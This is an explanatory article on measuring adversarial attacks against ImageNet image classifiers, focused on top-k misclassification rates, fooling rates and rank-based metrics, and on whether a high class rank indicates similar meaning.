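# Top-k misclassification rates as a measure of how close adversarial predictions are to the correct class

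## Ranked predictions, ImageNet labels and adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" or "airliner". An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to the photograph to alter the classifier's prediction. A person would usually notice little or no difference. The top-k misclassification rate is the share of successful attacks in which the wrong class was already among the classifier's k most likely classes for the original image, where k is usually three or five. Researchers use it as an easily computed hint about whether the wrong class is similar to the correct one, such as another breed of dog, or unrelated.

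### From scores to a ranking

The classifiers are neural networks that take an image's pixel values as input and output one number for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this computation as $F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$, where $x$ is the image and $Z(x)$ is the list of logits. A logit is a class's raw score. It can be negative, has no natural unit, and is meaningful only in comparison with the logits of the other classes.

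Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but the formula does not guarantee that classes given a probability of 0.63 are correct 63% of the time. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest value.

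Take an invented classifier with only five classes and a photograph of a husky:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 5.0 | 63.0% | 1 |
| Malamute | 4.2 | 28.3% | 2 |
| Wolf | 3.0 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Airliner | −1.0 | 0.2% | 4 |
| Teapot | −2.0 | 0.1% | 5 |

Sorting the logits gives the same ranking as sorting the probabilities, because the divisor is the same for every class and a larger logit therefore always gives a larger probability. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between classes, however. If the husky logit were 12 instead of 5, the malamute's probability would drop from 28% to about 0.04%, but malamute would still rank second.

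Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true class ranks first, and top-k accuracy is the share whose true class ranks anywhere in the first k places. If the photograph in the table actually showed a malamute, it would count as an error for top-1 accuracy and as correct for top-2. Suppose this classifier ranks the true class first for six of ten photographs, second for two, third for one and fifth for one. Top-1 accuracy is then 60%, top-2 is 80%, top-3 is 90% and top-5 is 100%. Top-5 accuracy has to be 100% here because there are only five classes. It is informative with 1,000 classes, where five different labels picked at random would include the true one for only 0.5% of images.

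The top-5 error rate became popular through an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, according to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Contestants could submit five labels per image, partly because a photograph may show several objects but have only one official label. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human.

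A classifier can have high top-5 accuracy and low top-1 accuracy on the same class. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) lists the worst cases for a model that handles both images and text. The correct class was in the model's top five but not in first place for 82% of husky images, 90% of collie images and 94% of missile images.

### A thousand classes of uneven detail

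ImageNet is one of the datasets that researchers most often use to evaluate adversarial attacks and defences (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*). Its classes come from WordNet, a database of English words that groups nouns into "synsets", sets of synonyms that stand for one concept. WordNet arranges these synsets in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of canine. By August 2014, the ImageNet project had filled 21,841 synsets with some 14.2 million images that people had checked by hand (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

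In papers on adversarial attacks, "ImageNet" nearly always means the much smaller subset that the organisers made for the contest. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. Attacks usually start from the validation images because the classifier has not trained on them.

The organisers chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, which means "husky" and "dog" cannot both be on the list. The classes still differ in how specific they are. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* reports that 350 class names have further subtypes in WordNet and 650 have none.

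Russakovsky and colleagues explain that in the first year the organisers drew the list's synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, dropping, for instance, "New Zealand beach", which has no clear outline in a photograph. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether algorithms could tell very similar things apart. That brought the number of breeds to 120, whereas PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a single class for all dogs. The list stayed fixed after 2012.

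The rest of the list doesn't seem to follow a comparable plan. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the motive for the exact choice of classes "not entirely clear" and notes that only three of the 1,000 fall under "person": groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Ozbulak and colleagues group the classes into collections, each containing all the classes under one node of the hierarchy. They count 130 canine classes and 59 bird classes, but only 13 feline classes and four aircraft classes. The list also includes hay and manhole cover, which have no closely related classes.

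ImageNet has 129 other canine classes that a misclassified photograph of a dog could be assigned to, but only three other aircraft classes for a misclassified photograph of an airliner. If the wrong label were chosen uniformly at random from the other 999 classes, the dog would be labeled as another canine about 13% of the time, and the airliner as another aircraft about 0.3% of the time.

### Small changes that alter the label

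Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose another label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network label $x + r$ as $l$ while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. For AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest, they showed photographs of various things next to altered copies that looked the same but that the network all labelled "ostrich".

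Adversarial changes are so effective because they are computed, and random noise of the same size does far less. Szegedy and colleagues added such strong random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, but the classifier still got 51% right. Their computed changes were roughly a sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero.

The unperturbed image from which an attack starts is the source image. The class that the network predicts for it is the old label, and the class that it predicts after the attack is the new label. The change itself is the adversarial perturbation, and some limit on its size is part of the definition, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture would prove nothing. Two measures of size are common:

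- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound of 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 lets every value move by up to 16 steps.
- The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and it can stay small when a great many values each move a little.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, kept most of their experiments to an L-infinity bound of 16 or less, reasoning that people perceive such a change as slight noise, if they perceive it at all. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still uses this bound, written as 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such distance metric perfectly measures what people see as similar.

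An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. Which label it produces depends on the image, the network and the algorithm that computes the perturbation. A targeted attack, which is harder, aims for one wrong label that the attacker has chosen, as in the ostrich demonstration.

### Fooling a second model

An attacker often cannot inspect the network under attack, but can make adversarial examples on a different network instead. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their examples also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different images. Across their pairs of digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one network also fooled the other. This is called transfer, and a line of work now aims to improve it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark with a typical setup, computes adversarial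 examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tests them on others.

Targeted and untargeted transfer are easy to confuse with targeted and untargeted attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues define both kinds of transfer for an example that was computed on a first model to reach a chosen label, where both models had classified the source image correctly. If the source image shows a husky and the chosen label is "airliner", the transfer is targeted when the second model also predicts "airliner" and untargeted when it predicts any other wrong label, such as "malamute". A targeted attack can therefore result in untargeted transfer.

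On ImageNet, targeted transfer is far rarer than untargeted transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues observe that many studies therefore report only untargeted transfer and do not examine which classes the models assign to the adversarial examples.

A perturbation can transfer between networks even when it isn't tailored to the image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) computed a single pattern for each of six networks and added it to all 50,000 validation images. The patterns changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of the images on the networks they were computed for, and of 39% to 74% on the other five.

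### The fooling rate

Those percentages are fooling rates. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label the attack changes:

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\text{number of images with new label} \neq \text{old label}}{\text{number of images}}$$

Some papers compute the misclassification rate differently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, counts only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* reports an "attack success rate", the share of adversarial examples whose new label differs from the true class. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses "fooling rate" for the share of adversarial examples that deceive the target model, so the two terms overlap.

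Three ways of measuring an attack's success give slightly different figures. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 source images correctly, and an attack causes it to mislabel 60 of those 80. Of the 20 images it had already mislabeled, the attack changes six to another wrong label and four, by accident, to the right one. The label has changed for 70 of the 100 images, which is a fooling rate of 70%. Counting only the images that were labeled correctly at first gives 60 out of 80, or 75%. Comparing the new labels with the true classes gives an error rate of 76%, because 16 of the original 20 mistakes are still wrong. All three figures are the same if the experimenter discards the misclassified images before the attack, as Ozbulak and colleagues did.

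None of the three versions depends on which wrong label the network predicts. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) illustrate this in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* by running seven attacks against GoogLeNet on a photograph of a mixing bowl. The resulting labels included "eggnog", a drink that ImageNet's photographs show in a bowl-like container, as well as "wool" and "viaduct". Each counts as one success. Mopuri et al. add that ignoring the difference between wrong labels is a bigger problem on a dataset where 12% of the classes are dogs.

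Kurakin and colleagues had already complained that simple attacks on ImageNet tend to yield "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Whether such a mistake matters depends on what the classifier is for, but it is clearly different from labelling a dog as an aeroplane, and the fooling rate counts both errors equally.

The classifier's own ranking is an obvious place to look for the difference. In the five-class example, malamute ranked second and airliner fourth before any attack. Anyone who has run the classifier on the source image already has these ranks and doesn't need a class hierarchy or human judgments of how similar two labels are.

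## What a top-k rate under attack counts

The class rankings for the source image and the adversarial example can each indicate how bad an error is. Top-k accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images for which the true class is still among the first k classes in the attacked image's ranking. The top-k misclassification rate is based on where the new label stood in the source image's ranking. Papers use "top-5" for both quantities, and either can be high while the other is low.

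### The formulas

Write $r(c, x)$ for the rank that the classifier gives to class $c$ when it sees image $x$, so that the predicted class has rank 1. For the $i$-th image in an experiment, $x_i$ is the source image, $x'_i$ the attacked image, $y_i$ the true class, $o_i$ the old label and $n_i$ the new label. With $N$ attacked images, top-k accuracy under attack is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(y_i, x'_i) \le k\right]$$

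where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Let $S$ be the set of successful adversarial examples, those whose new label differs from the old one, and $|S|$ their number. The top-k misclassification rate is

$$M_k = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[r(n_i, x_i) \le k\right]$$

$A_1$ is ordinary accuracy on the attacked images. $M_1$ is always zero, because the old label is first in the source ranking and the new label must be a different class. The new label can therefore hold four possible places in a top-5 misclassification rate, and only two in a top-3 rate.

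Mopuri and colleagues wanted to know how far down the ranking an attack pushes the old label. Their "fooling rate at rank K", or FR@K, counts an attack as successful only if the old label ends up below the K-th place:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(o_i, x'_i) > K\right]$$

At K = 1 this is the ordinary fooling rate. It can only fall or stay level as K grows, since an attack that pushes a label out of the top ten has also pushed it out of the top five. (Their text says that a success leaves at least K − 1 other labels ahead of the old one. By the formula it is at least K.)

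If the classifier labeled every source image correctly, the old label is the true class, and FR@K is one minus top-k accuracy, or $\mathrm{FR@}K = 1 - A_K$. This holds for the experiments of Mopuri and colleagues, who used 10,000 correctly classified validation images. It fails for a set that includes images the classifier mislabeled. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a malamute "husky", and an attack drops husky to rank 20 and lifts malamute to first place. FR@5 counts this as a successful attack, but top-5 accuracy counts it as a correct prediction.

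Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, call the same formula the top-k fooling rate and design an attack, kFool, to maximise it. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A simple one-step attack changed the predicted label of 89% of the images but pushed the old label out of the top five for only 44%. kFool, set to k = 5, did so for 99.6%. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that will change the label, scored 100% at k = 1 and 0% at k = 5, meaning that it changed every image's label but never pushed the old one out of the top five. Tursynbek and colleagues explain that DeepFool usually just swaps the two highest-ranked classes.

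### Average ranks

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, point out that the fooling rate hides two different ways in which an attack can fall short. It may change the label only to a similar class. Or it may change the label to a very different class while the old label keeps a fairly high probability. They propose one measure for each, averaged over the misclassified images:

$$\text{New Label's Old Rank} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} r(n_i, x_i)$$

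$$\text{Old Label's New Rank} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} r(o_i, x'_i)$$

Neither can be lower than 2. Ganeshan and colleagues write that a stronger attack yields a "high" rank on both, meaning a large number, far down the list. They also plot what they call the generalizable fooling rate against k, citing Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, for the name.

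| Measure | Class to look up | In the ranking of | Images in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy under attack | True class | Attacked image | All attacked |
| Fooling rate at rank K | Old label | Attacked image | All attacked |
| Old Label's New Rank | Old label | Attacked image | Misclassified only |
| Top-k misclassification rate | New label | Source image | Misclassified only |
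| New Label's Old Rank | New label | Source image | Misclassified only |

The last two rows of the table use the same ranks, but they can give opposite impressions because one is an average and the other uses a cut-off. If nine of ten successful adversarial examples have new labels that ranked second for their source images, and the tenth has one that ranked 802nd, New Label's Old Rank is 82 and the top-5 misclassification rate is 90%. If all ten new labels had ranked sixth, the average is 6 and the top-5 rate is zero. An average over 1,000 possible ranks depends heavily on a few extreme cases, and the top-5 rate does not distinguish rank 6 from rank 1,000. Publishing the whole distribution of ranks would avoid both problems.

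### One husky, three attacks

In this example, a classifier with 1,000 classes is given a photograph of a husky. The invented logits below are for three of the classes, before and after each of three attacks, with ranks in brackets.

| Class | Source image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 14.0 (1) | 13.1 (2) | 12.8 (2) | 4.1 (60) |
| Malamute | 12.6 (2) | 13.3 (1) | 11.9 (3) | 15.2 (1) |
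| Airliner | −0.5 (640) | −0.4 (638) | 13.5 (1) | 0.3 (590) |

Attack A changes little. It lowers the husky logit by 0.9 and raises the malamute logit by 0.7, so the two classes swap ranks. Attack B leaves the dog classes almost where they were and moves airliner from 640th place to first. Attack C produces the same new label as attack A, malamute, but removes most of the evidence for husky, so 59 classes now outrank it.

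| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label | Malamute | Airliner | Malamute |
| Old label's new rank | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| New label's old rank | 2 | 640 | 2 |
| Correct for top-5 accuracy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success for FR@5? | No | No | Yes |
| Counts towards the top-5 misclassification rate? | Yes | No | Yes |

Both quantities show little change under attack A. They differ under attack B, where the classifier mistakes a dog for an aeroplane but top-5 accuracy still counts the prediction as correct because husky is ranked second. They differ in the opposite direction under attack C, which counts as an error even by the lenient top-5 standard, although the classifier has only mistaken one sled dog for another.

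Averaged over the three attacks, top-5 accuracy and the top-5 misclassification rate are both 67%, but the accuracy figure comes from attacks A and B, and the misclassification figure from A and C. Someone who took the 67% accuracy as a sign that two of the three errors were mild would be counting the airliner as a mild error.

### Accuracy curves and the missing label

Kurakin and colleagues plotted both top-1 and top-5 accuracy under attack for Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. They raised the L-infinity bound on the perturbation from 2 to 128 and compared three attacks:

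- The fast method moves every pixel value by the full allowance in a single step, in whichever direction makes the true class less likely.
- The basic iterative method does the same in many steps of one unit each.
- The least-likely class method also takes many small steps, but towards the class that the classifier had ranked last for the source image.

Even at the smallest bound, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly flat up to a bound of 32 and fell to almost zero at 128, where the noise is so strong that people can't recognise the image either. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than the fast method below a bound of 48, but larger bounds didn't make it more effective. The least-likely class method caused most images to be misclassified at fairly small bounds.

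The gap between the two curves has a precise meaning. It is the share of images whose true class ranks second to fifth. Kurakin and colleagues give exact figures for random samples of 102 images at a bound of 16. Under the fast method, top-1 accuracy was 36.3% and top-5 accuracy 58.8%, which works out at 23 images with the true class just below first place. Under the basic iterative method the figures were 28.4% and 31.4%, a gap of only three images. As a share of the misclassified images, that is 35% for the fast method and 4% for the basic iterative method. (Each method had its own sample, and the classifier already had some of the images wrong before the attack, so the comparison is rough.)

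The figures show that the basic iterative method pushes the true class much further down the ranking, but they don't show which class replaced it, so they don't support the conclusion that this method causes more serious confusions. The two curves would look the same whether all the misclassified dogs became other dogs, as in attack C, or all became aeroplanes. The least-likely class method is the only one of the three for which a reader can say something about the new label, because the attack is designed to make the new label the class that had ranked 1,000th, and does so whenever it reaches its target.

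The two measures are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. Kurakin and colleagues also printed adversarial images and photographed the prints with a phone. They write that, with the fast method at a bound of 16, about two thirds of such photographs would be "top-1 misclassified" and about one third "top-5 misclassified". In their sense, an image is top-5 misclassified when its true class is *outside* the top five predictions for the attacked image, which is a severe failure. By contrast, an image counts towards the top-5 misclassification rate when its new label is *inside* the top five predictions for the source image, which is supposed to be a mild failure.

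### Whose ranking, when the attack transfers

A single classifier gives only one ranking of the classes for the source image. A transfer experiment involves at least two, because the attacker computes the adversarial example on one model and uses it to fool another, which may rank the classes differently.

Suppose an attacker computes an adversarial example of the husky on ResNet-50 and tries it on VGG-16, which labels it "Norwegian elkhound". VGG-16 had ranked elkhound fourth for the source image, and ResNet-50 had ranked it ninth. The example counts towards the top-5 misclassification rate under VGG-16's ranking but not under ResNet-50's. Ozbulak and colleagues use the ranking of the target model, which is VGG-16 here.

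The target model's ranking seems the right choice for judging the error itself, since it shows whether the new label was already a strong candidate for the network that predicted it. An attacker who can't query the target has only the ranking from the model used to create the attack, and might want to know how well that ranking predicts the target's labels. The choice between rankings rarely arises for top-k accuracy under attack, because the experimenter reads that accuracy off the target model's output for the attacked image.

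### How much chance would produce

A rate of 50% or 70% means little until one knows what an attack with no preference among the wrong labels would score. If the classifier has $C$ classes, the true class ranks first for the source image, and the new label is equally likely to be any of the others, the expected rate is

$$\frac{k-1}{C-1}$$

With 1,000 classes, the rate expected by chance is 4/999, or 0.4%, for k = 5 and 2/999, or 0.2%, for k = 3. The overall top-5 rate of about 71% that Ozbulak and colleagues report is far higher. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the chance rate for k = 5 is 4/9, or 44%, so a top-5 misclassification rate of 50% there would be only slightly above chance.

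Restricting errors to canine classes doesn't raise the chance level much either. If an attack changed the husky's label to one of the other 129 canine classes at random, and the husky's top five were all canines, the new label would be in the top five 4 times in 129, or about 3% of the time.

But the uniform baseline is too simple for some attacks. Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, tend to make a model assign the same few labels to many different images. Mopuri and colleagues found that, for one such pattern on GoogLeNet, the new labels for all 50,000 validation images covered only 17% of the classes. The chance level then depends on how often those classes rank near the top without the attack. On average, a class ranks second to fifth for 0.4% of images, but a class that suits many pictures may do so for several percent. If the labels an attack most often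 produces each ranked second to fifth for 3% of source images, the expected rate would be around 3% even if the new label were unrelated to the image.

To get a better baseline for such attacks, the experimenter can look up each new label in the ranking of another source image, picked at random, and compute the top-k rate from these mismatched pairs. Any amount by which the real rate exceeds this baseline reflects a connection between the label and the image.

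### What the rate leaves out of the denominator

The top-k misclassification rate is divided by the number of successful adversarial examples, so it doesn't show how many there were. For example, suppose two attacks are run on the same 1,000 images, and assume for now that a new label is a near miss if it was in the source image's top five and a distant error otherwise.

| | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
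|---|---|---|
| Images fooled | 100 | 500 |
| Near misses | 90 | 475 |
| Top-5 misclassification rate | 90% | 95% |
| Distant errors | 10 | 25 |
| Distant errors as a share of all 1,000 images | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The stronger attack produces two and a half times as many distant errors, but it looks less harmful by this rate alone because a higher share of its errors are near misses. The rate can also make a useful defence look bad. If a defence reduced the number of fooled images from 500 to 100 and the number of distant errors from 25 to 10, the top-5 misclassification rate would fall from 95% to 90%. The remaining errors would seem more serious on average, even though there would be fewer errors of every kind.

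Reporting the fooling rate next to $M_k$ solves this, because together they give the share of all attacked images that received a new label from outside the top k:

$$\text{fooling rate} \times (1 - M_k)$$

For the weaker attack that is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1.0%, and for the stronger one 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

Top-k accuracy under attack has the opposite weakness. It is calculated over all attacked images, including those on which the attack failed and the true class stayed in first place. If a classifier labels every image in a set correctly and an attack changes only 10% of those labels, top-5 accuracy can't fall below 90%, however far the true class drops in the ranking for that 10%. To compare how far two attacks lower the true class's rank when they succeed, one has to count only the misclassified images, as with the 35% and 4% worked out above.

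Transfer experiments often pool results from many pairs of models, so each pair counts in proportion to the number of successful adversarial examples it supplies. Suppose one pair yields 9,000 successful examples with a top-5 misclassification rate of 80%, and another yields 1,000 with a rate of 40%. The pooled rate is 76%, which describes a typical successful example. The plain average of the two rates, 60%, is the figure for a typical pair of models.

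## Why a high rank is taken as a sign of similar meaning

The top-k misclassification rate depends only on the classifier's scores, which contain no direct information about what the class names mean. Reading a high rate as a sign of mild errors therefore assumes that the classes near the top of the ranking are related to the true class. The ImageNet contest made the top five a familiar cut-off, but its organisers chose it for a different reason.

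### Why the contest allowed five guesses

Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have been too expensive, so the organisers gave each photograph one label. Russakovsky and colleagues use the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The image doesn't show which of the two was chosen as the label, but an algorithm with five guesses can name both.

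In the early ImageNet contests, the organisers also measured nearness of meaning with a hierarchical error, which scored each mistake by the height of the lowest node in the ImageNet hierarchy that contains both the predicted and the correct class. They reasoned that confusing two breeds of dog does less harm than confusing a dog with a container ship. But hierarchical, top-1 and top-5 error all ranked the competing algorithms in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, which was the simplest and suited the dataset best.

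That agreement is weak evidence that top-5 error reflects meaning. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes of every kind will score better than others on all three measures, even if the measures differ in which individual mistakes they count as bad.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, confirm that top-5 scoring does not penalise most confusions between objects in the same picture, as the organisers intended. They also find that it inflates accuracy on photographs of a single object, because an answer counts as correct even when most of its guesses are wrong. If a photograph shows only a husky, at least three or four of the five guesses have to be wrong. Any allowance for near misses is a side effect that depends on which classes happen to come second to fifth, though it looks deliberate when those guesses are malamute and other sled dogs.

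### The argument in three steps

The case for treating rank as a sign of meaning goes roughly like this:

1. The classes that rank just below the first look like the object in the source image.
2. Classes that look alike are related in meaning.
3. So if an attack changes the label to one of the source image's top k classes, the new label is a near miss.

A label outside the top five can also be close in meaning to the correct class. When the correct class is a husky, for example, far more than four other classes are canines, so some of them must rank outside the top five.

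The first step is plausible because of how a network computes its logits. The last layer receives a list of numbers, called features, that summarise the image. Each class has a weight for every feature, and its logit is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights (plus a constant, which the example below leaves out). With three invented features, the husky photograph from the first example could get its logits like this:

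| Feature | Amount in the photograph | Husky weight | Malamute weight | Airliner weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fur | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Pointed ears | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Metal wings | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| **Logit** | | **5.0** | **4.2** | **−1.0** |

The network's weights for "husky" and "malamute" are similar, so an image that gives one a high logit will usually give the other a high logit too. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, most of which have no simple name, and these can respond to the background as well as the object. If one feature responded to snow, and the training photographs of skis were full of snow, "ski" would move up the ranking for a husky standing in a snowy field. The first step of the argument would then fail, even though the network was working normally.

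Neither of the first two steps mentions an attack, so researchers can test both on ordinary photographs.

### How well the runners-up fit the picture

Classifiers usually train on one label per image, so training doesn't directly reward a sensible second choice. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, checked whether the second and third choices are sensible anyway. They collected new labels for the validation images, allowing several per image, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of them. The second and third predictions were much less accurate than the first but far better than chance, which is about 0.1% because there are 1,000 classes and an average of 1.2 new labels per image.

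The test is stricter than the argument requires, because it counts a second prediction as wrong even when its meaning is close to that of the correct label. If an image has only one valid label and the first prediction is right, the second must be wrong. For a photograph of a lone husky, a second prediction of "malamute" counts as wrong, just as "teapot" would.

Tsipras and colleagues collected more direct evidence, though only as a preparatory step. For each of 10,000 validation images, they pooled the top-five lists of ten models with the official label, which gave about 14 different labels per image. They then asked crowd workers whether the image contained an object matching each label. An image typically had fewer than five labels that workers often accepted. The workers weren't strict, since for nearly 40% of the images they accepted some other label at least as often as the official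 one, and non-experts readily accept a similar breed of dog. Many of the labels they rejected therefore probably didn't strike them as very close.

Some of the ten models were weak, and pooling their lists combines the odd predictions of each. A single good classifier's top five would presumably fit the photograph better, but a top-five list still includes some classes for reasons that a person looking at the photograph would not see.

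### Do classes that look alike belong together?

For the second step, the most encouraging results come from Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*. They used 253 ImageNet classes from ten broad groups (superclasses): birds, boats, cars, cats, dogs, fruit, fungi, insects, monkeys and trucks. A network trained to name only the group was right for 96.52% of the test images, while a network of the same design trained to name the exact class was right for 71.18%. They conclude that when a network names the wrong class, it usually picks another class from the correct group.

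Wen and colleagues infer this from the gap and don't count the mistakes directly. Their figures allow two rough estimates of the share of mistakes that cross group boundaries. The exact-class network was wrong on 28.8% of the images and the group network on 3.5%. If both crossed group boundaries equally often, about 12% of the exact-class network's mistakes would cross them. Wen and colleagues also trained a separate network for each group and told the system which group each test image belonged to. This removed all confusion between groups, but accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 75.07%, which eliminated about 13% of the mistakes.

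On either estimate, nearly nine in ten of the network's mistakes stayed within the group, compared with about 27% for random wrong labels, so the mistakes are clearly related to meaning. The random rate is that high mostly because 116 of the 253 classes are dogs.

However, the choice of groups makes the result look better than it would on the full list of classes. Birds, boats and mushrooms are easy to tell apart, and the experiment leaves out the furniture, clothing, tools and kitchenware that make up much of ImageNet. The group network often confused the two groups that do resemble each other, labelling 17.7% of truck photographs "car" and 8.4% of car photographs "truck". Cars and trucks are similar in meaning, so the number of mistakes that cross group boundaries also depends on where the researchers draw those boundaries.

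Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, looked for similarity inside the network by comparing the weights that the last layer assigns to each class, as in the table above. They did this for eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For each network, they kept the 99 strongest links that connect all the classes without forming a loop. For each linked pair, they found the most specific WordNet concept that includes both classes and recorded its level in the hierarchy, where "entity" is at level 1 and "golden retriever" is at level 18.

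The shared concepts lay at an average level of 7.1 to 7.6 across the networks. When the links were chosen by similarity in WordNet itself, the average was about 8.5, so the networks came fairly close to what the hierarchy allows with these 100 classes. Filus and colleagues describe levels 7 to 9 as specific categories, which seems generous, at least for the lower end, since level 7 on the path to "golden retriever" is "animal". An average like this can also come from a mixture of very close pairs and unrelated ones.

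Filus and colleagues then compared the links with the networks' mistakes. Networks whose linked classes shared deeper concepts also tended to confuse the classes that their weights made similar. This supports the idea that similar weights lead to confusion, although eight networks is a small sample.

In exceptional cases, classes with different meanings have similar weights. One network had similar weights for "bolete", a mushroom, and "coral reef", probably because both show clusters of rounded growths. Another linked the toucan to the green mamba. Filus and colleagues suggest that both animals have green markings and appear in similar surroundings. If an attack changed the label of a toucan photograph to "green mamba", the new label could easily have been in the top five before the attack, even though a toucan is a bird and a green mamba is a snake.

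Human reviewers have noticed similar cases among ordinary errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, a model labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle" because of their shape. The mixing bowl whose label changed to "eggnog" in the experiment by Mopuri and colleagues is probably another example.

### Things that appear in the same photograph

A class can also rank highly because the photograph contains it. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows an image with the official label "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. All three are ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should rank them all near the top, even though an ox and a barn have almost nothing in common as concepts. The organisers introduced top-5 scoring for cases like this one and the earlier example of the strawberry and the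 apple.

Some classes usually appear with others. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the images of desktop computers and a keyboard in 78%. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels for such an image at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. The other correct labels probably rank close behind the official one.

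The associated object doesn't have to be present. Peychev and colleagues describe a photograph of a ski mask in front of snowy mountains that a model labelled "ski", although it contained no skis. To find such errors automatically, they collected 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in more than one ImageNet photograph and don't belong to the same group of similar classes. An error counts as a "spurious correlation" if the predicted class and a valid label form one of these pairs. For the best models, spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the remaining errors on artifacts, meaning man-made objects. They are much less common for animals and other organisms.

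Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. They divided ImageNet into 11 broad groups and found that a ResNet-50 often confused certain groups that differ greatly in meaning. People confused the same groups when they had to choose a main object. These were largely groups whose objects tend to appear in the same photographs.

An attack can change an image's label to one that ranked high for the source image without the result being a near miss. If the label changes from "ski mask" to "ski" and there are no skis in the picture, the new label is wrong, and the two labels are probably fairly far apart in WordNet. If it changes from "ox" to "barn", the labels are even less alike, but the new one correctly describes part of the picture.

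### Two labels for the same thing

Some ImageNet classes are effectively duplicates. Beyer and colleagues list "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". The last pair probably explains why the correct class so often ranked just below first for the missile images mentioned earlier.

Other classes overlap. A tusker is any animal with tusks, so nearly every photograph of an African elephant also shows a tusker, but a tusker can also be a boar. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", that crowd workers couldn't reliably tell apart. On some of these pairs, even the best models were right less than 40% of the time, and none did much better than guessing between the two classes.

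*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes duplicate images in the dataset that have different labels. A classifier that gives one label per image cannot be right about all the copies.

Duplicate labels are consistent with the argument that a high rank indicates similar meaning. If an attack changes "sunglass" to "sunglasses", the new label was almost certainly in the top five before the attack, and its meaning is about as close to the original as possible. But the classifier has still recognized the object correctly. Such changes therefore raise both the fooling rate and the top-k misclassification rate without providing any evidence of how the classifier fails.

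### How many apparent errors are errors

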